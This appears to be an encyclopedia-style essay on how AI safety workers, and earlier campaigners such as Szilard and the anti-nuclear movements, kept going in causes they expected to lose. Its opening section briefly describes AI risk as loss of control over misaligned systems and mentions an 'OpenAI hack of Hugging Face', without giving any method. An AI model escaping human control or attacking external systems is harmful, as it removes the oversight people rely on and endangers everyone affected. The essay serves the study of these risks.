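# Persisting in causes that looked hopeless: historical cases and what AI safety workers take from them

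## Why people working on AI risk look to earlier causes

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through research, policy or campaigning. Some people working on it think they will probably fail. Others have worked with a similar expectation, including physicists who tried to head off a nuclear arms race after 1945, dissidents in the Soviet bloc and archivists in the Nazi ghettos. A long-odds cause is one whose participants think success is unlikely within the time that matters to them. Anyone deciding whether to devote a career to such a cause has a practical interest in how earlier people kept going and whether their efforts made any difference.

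### What AI safety workers fear, and how likely they think it is

People working on AI risk worry most about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad ways this could happen. People might use extremely powerful AI as a weapon or to make biological and chemical weapons, or they might lose control of the AI itself. The technical problem behind the second path is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Nobody knows how to do this reliably for a system much more capable than the people checking it.

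In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him but stayed at the company. In a post reproduced in Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of things going very badly at 10 to 25%, according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*.

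These are terrible numbers, but at Hubinger's stated minimum or within Amodei's range, humanity is still more likely than not to survive. AI safety work can still seem unlikely to succeed to the smaller group of researchers who put the danger much higher, or to someone who thinks humanity will probably survive but doubts that AI safety workers will have much influence on the outcome.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for longer than almost anyone, belongs to the gloomier group. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reported that the institute had grown increasingly pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time. In response, MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority, ahead of technical research.

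*Have we already lost?* (April 2026), a series of posts, discusses doubts about whether the AI safety community still has influence. Its writer had helped to propose one of the field's main policy ideas. In the series, "lost" means that the community has passed a point after which catastrophe is likely and effectively outside its control. The series starts from the plan as the writer understood it in 2024: buy time, mainly through voluntary promises by AI companies; build AI systems good enough to speed up research but weak enough to manage; then use them to solve the remaining technical and political problems.

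By 2026 much of that plan looked shaky. The promises were supposed to make companies halt development when tests showed dangerous capabilities. According to *Have we already lost?*, this is unlikely to work because most companies wrote looser versions and Anthropic later weakened its own. AI had progressed fast enough that coding could plausibly be almost fully automated by 2028. The more ambitious research programmes had mostly not succeeded, most of the field's talent (weighted by skill) had gone to Anthropic, and the US administration openly opposed AI safety as a project.

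*Have we already lost?* still answers no to its title question. It points out that almost nobody in the industry wants to die, that the US public distrusts AI (mostly over jobs and electricity), and that improvised methods of keeping models well behaved had worked at higher levels of capability than some people expected. The last reason has held up least well. It rested partly on the absence of coherent, goal-directed misconduct by AI systems, and the posts predate the OpenAI hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The hack helped bring fears about loss of control into the national conversation.

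People respond to this outlook in different ways. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left the company in 2026 with a letter warning of several interconnected crises, including AI. He planned to explore a poetry degree, according to The New Indian Express' *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost*. Others have become more committed to the work. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports from a picnic held between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, where Matthew Khoriaty said he had turned down a software job at nearly $200,000 a year for a safety fellowship at a third of the pay. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI, said he had decided to spend the rest of his life on making AI "not kill everyone". He also steps into crosswalks while cars are still coming, reasoning that saving ten seconds is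 worth a tiny risk of death because he doesn't expect to have much more time. Dony Christie, the organiser, compared his role to a night watchman's.

These remarks show people reorganising their lives around an estimate of the odds. They are not evidence of how common perseverance is, because few people who had given up would attend a picnic for people worried about AI.

### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post announcing that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. He considered the chance of survival so low that doubling it would take it "from 0% to 0%", and said people find it hard to motivate themselves to work for that. He proposed that they aim instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

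The post's date understandably confused readers about whether it was serious. Yudkowsky endorsed a reading in which two parts were jokes and the rest was sincere. The first joke was the title, since MIRI had not adopted such a strategy and did not ask its staff to think in these terms. The second was the closing exchange, in which an imagined reader asks whether the whole post is an April Fool's prank and gets a cheerful yes. Not all of Yudkowsky's colleagues shared his estimate. Five MIRI researchers who had answered a survey about a year earlier put the chance of catastrophe at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98%.

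In the post, Yudkowsky gives "dignity" a technical definition, measuring it in the log odds of humanity's survival. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

| Change in the chance of survival | Odds before | Odds after | Bits gained | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
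| 1% to 2% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 98 | 1.01 | 1 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 to 1 | 51 to 49 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 50% to 66.7% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.00 | 16.7 |

Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds one percentage point, as does raising it from 50% to 51%, but the first step is about eighteen times as large when measured in bits of log-odds. Someone who thinks the position is dire can therefore do work that counts as a full bit of progress, even though the chance of survival has barely moved.

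*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* explains why Yudkowsky preferred to change the goal from survival to raising the odds of survival. People who care about a goal and see no decent chance of reaching it often do nothing, even when some action would help a little. They could change their psychology, which is hard. They could persuade themselves that some plan will probably work, but the false belief would spread to their other beliefs and lead to bad decisions. Changing the goal ought to distort their choices less.

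Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so ranking plans by their overall chance of success gives the same order on either scale. The scales can disagree when someone compares efforts made at different times. Doubling the odds of survival, a gain of one bit, adds about one percentage point when the chance is 1% and nearly seventeen when it is 50%. Yudkowsky seems to have judged his own efforts by percentage points. He wrote that he had fought hardest when survival looked closer to an even chance, because effort counted for more then, and that he had partly burned himself out doing it.

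Much of the post is about honesty. Yudkowsky warned against picking a clever scheme and assuming it will work because otherwise everyone dies, since people who allow themselves one such assumption soon make several and end up planning for a world that doesn't exist. He also ruled out lying to keep spirits up and breaking ethical rules in desperation. His practical argument was that if humanity survives, it will be because something unexpectedly went right and people who had kept their judgement and credibility were ready to use it. He argued this from the nature of hard engineering problems rather than from history, but earlier causes offer evidence on whether unexpected openings come and whether the people who kept working are the ones who use them.

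### Playing to one's outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's pessimism for the sake of argument, along with the aim of maximising log odds, but rejected the slogan of dying with dignity. He proposed "play to your outs" instead, a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will usually lose by trying to limit the damage. They do better to work out which future draws would still allow a win (the "outs") and play as though one of them were coming, however unlikely.

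Ladish thought the two strategies were identical but that their wording affected people differently. "Dying with dignity" made him picture a terminally ill patient who has accepted death, whereas a card player at long odds is alert and still trying to win. He wanted to keep hope as a motive while being realistic about the probabilities. He was very confident that the dignity framing was bad for him, but not very confident that his own would suit people in general. He acknowledged that his evidence was thin. Besides introspection, it consisted of one conversation with a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that every plan would fail.

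Commenters objected to Ladish's analogy because a Magic player can often list the outs, while nobody can do so in life. A person who stakes everything on the one escape route they have thought of may wreck others they never noticed. If one possible escape is that the next few years turn out less bad than feared, ordinary sensible play beats a desperate gamble. Another commenter observed that a hugely damaging plan is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem, so a few readers drawing the wrong lesson would be enough to cancel the good done by the rest. Ladish called this a legitimate concern. He had already written that playing to outs might mean spending most of one's time looking for them, and he admitted in the comments that he currently knew of none. That brings his advice close to Yudkowsky's, which is to improve the general position and be ready.

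Ladish also complained that dignity "doesn't really hold any water next to the dying part". Readers of Yudkowsky's post made the same objection more bluntly. One argued that dignity exists in human minds and is worth nothing if those minds are gone. This fails as a criticism of the measure, because dignity in the technical sense is a better chance of survival. But Yudkowsky meant more than that by the word. He also wrote that it would be sadder for humanity to end without anyone having made a serious attempt, which gives the attempt value whether or not it works. The objection does apply to that claim, because someone who cares only about survival has no reason to be consoled by a good effort that failed.

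### The turn to history

Both writers were arguing about which attitude keeps people working when the odds are bad, and neither had much evidence beyond temperament. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* does mention soldiers facing awful odds, who supposedly resolve to fight until they die instead of persuading themselves that a miracle will save them, but it cites no real examples.

In January 2023, Linch (2023) asked effective altruists *How did our historical moral heroes deal with severe adversity*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it includes many AI safety workers. Linch was writing after a bad year in which the part of the movement concerned with the long-term future had lost about three quarters of its resources and someone Linch had thought close to the community had done serious harm. There was also "the general impending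 sense of doom". Linch had previously drawn comfort from the lives of intellectual ancestors, and asked in particular about the English utilitarians and the Mohists, an ancient Chinese school of thinkers who had helped to defend states that were conquered anyway. Linch opened with C. S. Lewis's warning, written about the atomic bomb, against "exaggerating the novelty of our situation".

Vidur Kapur answered with examples of utilitarians who persevered or relied on friends. When Jeremy Bentham's plan for a reformed prison failed, he took up other causes, including an end to corporal punishment in schools. When John Stuart Mill's political circle broke up in the early 1840s, he used the time to finish a book on logic that he had put off for over a decade. Henry Sidgwick turned to his friends in a Cambridge discussion society during his crises. Ozzie Gooen thought the utilitarians had had fairly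 comfortable lives and pointed to the harder lives of Frederick Douglass, who was enslaved for twenty years, and Nelson Mandela, who spent twenty-seven in prison. Effective altruists, by comparison, had lost one of their two billionaires. In a third reply, JonCefalu focused on George Washington's moral compromises and said little about how anyone coped with adversity.

Gooen's two reservations matter more than the examples. Many moral campaigners were probably too unpopular or unsuccessful to have a Wikipedia page today, so the examples reflect survivorship bias. The comparison also may not hold if managing advanced AI is harder than anything civilisation has faced before.

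Linch had asked how people coped, but Gooen replied by drawing encouragement from the great things that people in worse situations went on to do. Discussions of long-odds causes constantly shift between how people coped and what they achieved, and they tend to bring in a third subject.

Whether a cause can win depends on the strength of its opponents, the difficulty of the problem and the time left. Hubinger's 10% and Yudkowsky's near-zero are attempts to judge the chance of winning, and courage doesn't make either estimate more accurate.

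A small chance of preventing an enormous harm can justify the effort beforehand, but there may be nothing to show for it if the cause loses. Sometimes a lost campaign still achieves a delay, rescues a few people or leaves a record that others later use. Human extinction would leave nobody to use such a record, so the objection to dignity has more force for AI than for most lost campaigns.

How people keep going is a question of psychology and circumstance, and the answer may not depend on the answers to the other two questions. Someone sure of victory may still wear out within a year, and a person who expects defeat can work contentedly for decades because they like the people they work with. A belief that sustains a person may also be false. All three questions apply to each historical case that follows, and the same case may well be encouraging on one question and discouraging on another.

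## Atomic scientists against the arms race, 1945 to 1963

Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs spent the next two decades trying to prevent a nuclear arms race. They failed to stop the bombing of Japan or to bring atomic energy under international control. But in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons except underground, and the scientists' supporters give them part of the credit.

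Leo Szilard (1898–1964), a Hungarian-born physicist, took part in nearly every stage of the campaign. He was a pessimist who was often right. According to The New York Review of Books, he told his family in Budapest to emigrate a few days after Hitler took power, predicting that Hitler would soon overrun Europe. He also thought scientists could achieve a great deal in politics. In *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (Palladium, 2021), Zachary Lerangis describes Szilard's plan from the 1920s for a "Bund", an almost monastic order of brilliant young people who would take key positions in society and guide public opinion. Szilard never founded it, but he continued to expect governments to listen to the people who best understood the physics.

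### The patent and the letter to Roosevelt

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron could make an atom release two neutrons, those could do the same to two more atoms, and so on, until the material gave off an enormous amount of energy. He applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty two years later to keep it secret.

Szilard's patent helped give him a reputation for seeing a dangerous technology coming and acting in time, and AI Impacts, a research group, includes it in a list of early action on risks. Katja Grace tested that reputation in a 2015 case study for MIRI. She found that the patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military, according to the summary in MIRI's *New report*. The historian Alex Wellerstein had already shared his doubts with her in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. He told her that Szilard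 had described what would follow if a suitable reaction existed, when nobody knew of one. Nuclear fission, the splitting of the nucleus that makes a bomb possible, was still years from discovery, and Szilard wanted to begin his search at the wrong end of the periodic table, so British officials had some reason to think he was a crank.

Otto Hahn discovered fission in Germany in December 1938. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years and quickly saw that fission might make one possible. He asked other physicists not to publish on the subject. American, British and Danish colleagues agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused. His paper on the neutrons that fission releases prompted several governments to start nuclear programmes.

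Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. The Germans had made the same measurements badly, and Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, thinks Fermi's silence probably left them dependent on a vulnerable supply of heavy water. He adds that Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite, which the Germans apparently never noticed. Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

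In August 1939 Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, warning that Germany might be working on a bomb. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee, which authorised $6,000 and took months to pay it out. The serious effort began after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, though popular histories often treat the letter as the start of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had acted on the British report, and helped persuade influential people there. Wellerstein doubted that the letter had much effect on when the bomb arrived. Einstein still regretted it, and told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he "would have done nothing" had he known that the Germans would fail.

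### Going on record in 1945

By the end of 1944 it was becoming clear that Germany had no bomb project worth racing against. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, asked to go home because he had joined only to deter a German bomb. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, quotes the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote that no other scientist resigned from the project and that Rotblat kept quiet about his reasons because he was threatened with deportation.

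The Danish physicist Niels Bohr was meanwhile trying to prevent an arms race with the Soviet Union. He urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb in the hope of winning their cooperation. According to a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, which Langosco (2022) reviewed in *Linkpost*, Roosevelt encouraged Bohr but Churchill was furious, and in September 1944 the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and put Bohr under surveillance. Einstein heard of this and suggested that they approach leading scientists abroad themselves, according to CERN Courier, but Bohr felt bound by wartime security rules. Ord points out that Bohr's plan would have risked little, since Soviet spies already had access to the most advanced American secrets.

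Szilard's views had changed a good deal by 1945. In January 1944 he had written to Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, that political action to control uranium would hardly be possible unless atomic bombs were first used in the war and the public understood their power. Hargittai quotes the letter in *Leo Szilard* and describes how Germany's surrender made Szilard doubt whether the bombs should be used at all.

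By then Szilard was also trying to reach the White House. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* describes how, in March 1945, he drafted another letter for Einstein to sign, this time about control of the bomb after the war. Roosevelt died before seeing it. President Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, who would soon be secretary of state. Szilard argued against bombing Japan, warned of an arms race and proposed that a group of scientists advise the cabinet directly. Byrnes wrote that Szilard's manner and "his desire to participate in policymaking" had made an unfavourable impression.

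In June a committee at Szilard's Chicago laboratory made the case more formally. James Franck chaired it, and its members included Szilard and the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch. The Franck Report predicted that America's monopoly would last only a few years. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any agreement on control, so the United States should first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. The government's scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, looked for a suitable demonstration, found none and recommended using the bomb on Japan.

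Szilard later recalled knowing by July that he could not dissuade the government, but he circulated a petition to the president anyway. Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, asked colleagues to go on record "however small the chance might be" that they would influence events. He wrote that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against Nazi crimes and rejected the excuse that protest would have been useless, even though a German who protested risked his life. The scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors, and since the public did not know about the bomb, nobody else could object.

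This reason for acting hardly depends on the odds of success. Under Yudkowsky's measure of dignity, a petition almost certain to fail would earn very little credit. Szilard thought that hopelessness was a bad excuse for silence, and that he and his colleagues had already said so about other people.

The first version of Szilard's petition, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out using the bomb in the current phase of the war. It gathered 59 signatures in Chicago. Szilard softened it to attract more support. In the 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he allowed that the bomb might be justified if Japan refused to surrender after the Americans had published detailed terms. Seventy people signed this version, including Szilard. The petition probably never reached Truman.

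Szilard slightly underestimated the risks. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later looked for grounds to punish him and wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser to ask whether Szilard had leaked secrets, according to the Nuclear Museum. Someone drew up lists sorting the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noting when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers that officials used these lists for retaliation.

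### The failure of international control

After Hiroshima the scientists could argue in public, and they were much better at this than at private lobbying. The army wanted to keep control of the American nuclear programme. Szilard campaigned against this in the press and in Congress, and in 1946 the Atomic Energy Act gave the programme to a civilian commission. Groves was angry and suspected Szilard of having written the act. The act was the early campaign's clearest victory, but it did not put scientists in charge, and the commission went on building bombs.

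Rabinowitch helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945 and edited it for most of the rest of his life. He later described its purpose as scaring people into being rational. The Doomsday Clock first appeared on its cover in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had signed Szilard's petition, chose that position because it looked good. Rabinowitch moved the hand to three minutes to midnight after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. From then on, the editors set the clock by their judgement of the danger, not by calculating the odds.

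The scientists' larger aim was international control, and for a time powerful people shared it. Wellerstein told Grace that even military men commonly supported the idea just after the war. Bush had urged it on the secretary of war, and in September 1945 he warned Truman that the alternative was a secret arms race. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal published a plan that owed much to Oppenheimer. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. Any such plant in national hands would break the agreement, so inspectors would not need to judge whether its purpose was peaceful.

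In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a revised plan that added punishments for violators and let no country veto them. Under the Baruch Plan the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were in place, so the Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors and give up their own bomb project while America was still armed. The Soviet government wanted countries to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first, which would have required the Americans to disarm based on a promise from a closed dictatorship.

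Belfield attributes the failure to American lack of interest and to Stalin's distrust. But a study by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Langosco quotes in the comments on his review, concluded that better policymaking would probably not have produced international control in 1945 or 1946, and that success would have required "radically different historical circumstances". That seems right, because the Soviet Union already had a bomb project and excellent spies, so it had little reason to accept a temporary American monopoly in exchange for a seat on an international authority.

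Einstein chaired the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, a small group formed in 1946 to pay for public education about the bomb. In a fund-raising telegram that year, he warned that humanity was drifting "toward unparalleled catastrophe". The committee was asking Americans to support an agreement with the Soviet Union just as relations between the two countries were collapsing, and it faded away within a few years. According to Palladium, it is the only organisation Szilard co-founded that no longer exists.

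Szilard became a professor of biophysics at the University of Chicago in 1946, according to AIP's *Leo Szilard*, but he stayed active in politics. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Leo Szilard* describes him as a critic of the arms race he had helped to begin, and he seems to have seen himself similarly. In 1947 he wrote a short story, "My Trial as a War Criminal", in which he is charged over his part in the Manhattan Project. The physicist Zia Mian, accepting an award named after Szilard in 2019, traced his persistence to this sense of responsibility and quoted his explanation: "It is not necessary to succeed in order to persevere." Szilard added that people had to act on any margin of hope, however narrow.

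Guilt can keep a person working after hope of success has gone, because failure doesn't relieve it, but it doesn't explain everyone's persistence. Rotblat had less to feel guilty about than colleagues who stayed on the Manhattan Project to the end, yet he campaigned for longer than almost any of them. He moved into medical physics after the war and later wrote that he had wanted to decide for himself how people would use his work.

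### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 began an argument over whether the United States should develop the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Hans Bethe and the chemist James Conant opposed developing it, but Truman approved it in January 1950. Belfield notes in the comments on his post that the opponents then continued to take part in the programme. Bethe, one of the bomb's harshest critics, returned to Los Alamos to work on it.

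Szilard took the other side. He did not want an arms race, but he thought the Soviets were probably working on a hydrogen bomb and that the United States must not fall behind. Hargittai describes him going to the White House to warn that only one physicist, Edward Teller, was still working on the American weapon. Szilard had made a similar argument about Germany in 1939. This time there really was a race, and the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1953.

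By the late 1950s Szilard was telling fellow scientists that the world had become more stable now that both sides were heavily armed. *The atomic bomb*, a 2017 essay, similarly finds Thomas Schelling's theory of deterrence more convincing than Bohr's vision of cooperation. But Szilard also believed that survival in an armed world was basically a matter of luck. Nielsen (2026) gives some support to this in *Which Future?*, an essay on the risks of AI and other technologies, by pointing to at least two occasions when a single person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange.

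### Pugwash and the test ban

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of six megatons, but it produced fifteen, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. The accident made nuclear testing an international issue and gave the scientists another chance to be heard.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a statement warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race and asking governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Einstein signed it in the last days of his life, and Russell released it in July 1955 as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Two years later, scientists from both sides of the Cold War, including Szilard, Rabinowitch and Rotblat, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The meetings became a regular series, and Rotblat ran the organisation behind them for its first sixteen years.

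Pugwash required much less of governments than the plans of 1946, which had depended on governments accepting a world authority before the work could start. Soviet and American scientists could meet privately, discuss a technical problem and report what they learned to officials at home. They could keep doing this through years of bad relations between the two countries, whereas the Emergency Committee had needed quick public support.

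Linus Pauling, an American chemist, preferred to campaign publicly. In 1958 he presented the United Nations with a petition against nuclear testing that more than 9,000 scientists had signed. In 1963 the Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock back to twelve minutes to midnight.

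Supporters of Pugwash often say that its meetings helped bring about the treaty. The best evidence for this concerns verification. Governments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from a distance, but they could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban seemed to require inspectors on Soviet territory. In 1962 Soviet and American scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed using sealed, automatic earthquake monitors in place of some inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then took up the idea in letters to President Kennedy.

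This did influence the negotiation, but the two governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the part of the ban to which Pugwash had made its most specific traceable contribution.

Other causes of the 1963 test ban treaty look stronger than Pugwash. Fallout had frightened the public, and mass campaigns against testing had grown up in several countries. Official talks on a ban had been going on since 1958. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a reason to want an agreement. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the crisis at between one in three and even. Pugwash probably helped experts on the two sides understand each other, but it is much harder to believe that the treaty depended on it.

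The arms race continued after the treaty. Testing moved underground and the arsenals kept growing. A complete test ban opened for signature in 1996, but Mian observed in 2019 that it had still not come into force.

### What AI safety writers have concluded

Burja and Lerangis drew the most discouraging lesson about influence, concluding in their report that "to reliably affect decision-making, you must yourself be the decision-maker". Szilard and Bohr had expertise, good arguments and access to powerful people, and still failed. In an essay in Palladium, Lerangis adds a comparison with Bush, who knew how Washington worked, found allies before he approached Roosevelt, and won approval for a new research agency in a meeting of less than ten minutes. Szilard could get scientists to sign petitions, but he had no organisation behind him and nothing to bargain with.

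Langosco accepts a weaker version of this, that people who want influence need a good understanding of the institutions they deal with. A commenter on his review thought Szilard and Bohr had failed mainly because the task was so hard. The commenter also pointed out that governments did listen to scientists about the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Bush's record supports the commenter. He was the model insider and also wanted international control, but he didn't get it. Even if an American president had agreed with him, Stalin would have had to agree too.

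Toby Ord is more impressed by what individuals can do. He lists about fifteen people who seem to have dramatically affected the bomb's development, some perhaps changing its arrival date by a year or more, and he gives Szilard the largest role in getting the American government involved. This is hard to reconcile with the view Wellerstein gave Grace, that a similar committee would have appeared without Einstein's letter and that the institutions Bush and others built mattered more than any brilliant individual. Ord acknowledges that his list favours people whose actions turned out to matter, so it doesn't show how much a dedicated person can expect to achieve.

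Ord is also unsure whether the scientists did more good than harm. He credits them with foresight and some notable successes, but their technical work, passed on by spies, considerably sped up the Soviet bomb.

Belfield argues that fear of a German bomb drew the scientists into a race that Germany had not joined. The German leadership decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Without the scientists' advocacy and labour, he suggests, nuclear weapons might have arrived perhaps a decade later, after Stalin's death, when international control would have had a better chance. He worries that AI researchers will make the same mistake by convincing themselves that a rival, most likely China, is about to build advanced AI first. He advises them to make sure that a race is real before joining it, and to be suspicious when secrecy makes this hard to check.

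He concedes that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. Ord defends them more firmly. He regards a German bomb as a serious threat even in hindsight, because Germany's project had early political support and Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than America spent on the Manhattan Project.

Belfield's case against Szilard in particular also assumes that the letter to Roosevelt mattered. If Grace and Wellerstein are right, more of the responsibility lies with the scientists in Britain whose work led to the report of 1941. They included Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who were just as afraid of a German bomb, so the same mistake, if it was one, could have happened without Szilard.

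One reader objected that Belfield had built his lessons on two races that turned out to be imaginary. Belfield replied that he meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to claim that most races are imaginary. He himself mentions a case in which American officials underestimated a rival, expecting the Soviets to need ten years to build an atomic bomb when they took about four.

Belfield also tells scientists that they have a lot of power and should not give it up easily. This advice is more compatible with what Burja and Lerangis found than it seems, because the government could not build the bomb without the scientists' labour but could ignore their opinions once it had one. Rotblat left while the work was still going on, and the project continued without him. His colleagues never tried leaving together, so nobody knows what a mass resignation would have done.

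## Mass campaigns against nuclear weapons, 1957 to 1987

The scientists who campaigned against the arms race had no way to punish politicians who ignored them. From 1957, popular movements tried to put pressure on politicians through crowds and votes. They drew large numbers of people around 1960 and far more in the early 1980s, with a long slump in between. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap an entire class of missiles, and historians still argue about how much the protesters contributed.

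### Ban the bomb

Fear of fallout brought many people into the first campaigns. In 1954, fallout from a nuclear test at Bikini contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and large protests followed in Japan. In 1957 Americans founded the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which campaigned against testing. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) began in Britain that November and made a more radical demand, that Britain give up its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did.

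CND's best hope was the Labour Party, but the chances looked poor. At the party's 1957 conference Aneurin Bevan, the hero of its left wing, warned against sending him "naked into the conference chamber" without a hydrogen bomb. The conference rejected unilateral disarmament by 5,836,000 votes to 781,000, with trade unions voting on behalf of their members. Campaigners turned to the public. Their marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, 52 miles away, began in 1958 and grew to tens of thousands of people. In 1960 the Labour conference voted for unilateral disarmament.

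Hugh Gaitskell, the party leader, promised to "fight, and fight, and fight again" to reverse the decision. According to ZNetwork's *Collins vs Russell*, he won back eleven unions in the following months, and the 1961 conference restored the old policy. The campaign had taken three years to overturn a seven-to-one majority and lost its own within a year. CND had noted that in all but one of the unions supporting it, the leaders had given way reluctantly to their members, which helps explain how quickly the unions changed back.

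### The slump

The 1963 test ban treaty dealt with fallout, which had frightened people most, and the movement shrank. Some CND members had already stood for Parliament. Their candidates won 1,534 votes in total at the 1964 general election, and a successor group won 163 in 1966.

The sociologist Frank Parkin sent questionnaires to CND supporters in 1965 and 1966 to find out what they got from the campaign. He distinguished "instrumental" action, which aims at a concrete goal, from "expressive" action, which satisfies people because it expresses their values. He placed middle-class campaigners largely in the expressive category. Anderson (1989) summarised Parkin's argument in *In Their Own Words* as the claim that CND was an emotional prop for alienated, highly educated people. The argument hurt, and people were still writing books to attack it more than twenty years later. The socialist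 writer Peter Sedgwick thought that Parkin's own data did not support the conclusion.

The survey's timing is a more serious problem. The World Socialist Movement's *Book Review* pointed out that CND had changed between 1958 and 1965. Anyone who had joined expecting to win soon had good reason to leave before the questionnaires arrived. A single survey can't show whether people with expressive motives stayed longer or whether those who stayed changed their reasons as their hopes fell. In either case, a motive that doesn't depend on results probably helps people keep going through a slump, but it also gives them less reason to notice when their tactics aren't working.

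The people and organisations that had lasted proved useful when fear of nuclear war returned at the end of the 1970s. In Britain, CND still existed, so former members could rejoin it. In the United States, old pacifist groups such as the Fellowship of Reconciliation helped launch a new campaign, whose first national coordinator, Randy Kehler, had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War.

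### Missiles in Europe and the Freeze

In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to base new American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe in response to the Soviet SS-20, while offering to negotiate limits on both sides. The next year, E. P. Thompson, Mary Kaldor and others launched European Nuclear Disarmament (END) to rid Eastern and Western Europe of nuclear weapons. CND had about 250,000 members by 1983, including local members, and Bromley and Rosenberg, in *After Exterminism*, think this probably matched the Labour Party's membership. Women set up a peace camp at Greenham Common, an air base due to receive cruise missiles, and protesters encircled it in December 1982. More than 300,000 people gathered in London's Hyde Park in October 1983. The first missiles arrived at Greenham the following month.

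The American campaign began with more optimism. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told a meeting of activists in December 1979 that they should ask both superpowers, not just the United States, to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. If they did, she said, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree". She helped draw up the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign's plan for 1980 to 1984, which started with peace groups and ended with elections. The organisers put their headquarters in St Louis, away from the East Coast, to look as mainstream as possible.

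Forsberg was right about the public. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, gives these results:

| Date | Test of support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | Ballot in western Massachusetts | Won in 59 of 62 towns |
| March 1982 | Vermont town meetings | Won in 159 of 180 |
| June 1982 | Rally in New York City | Nearly a million people |
| Autumn 1982 | Referendums in ten states | Won in nine |
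| 1983 | Average of five opinion polls | 72% for, 20% against |
| Spring 1983 | Resolution in Congress | Passed the House, failed in the Senate |

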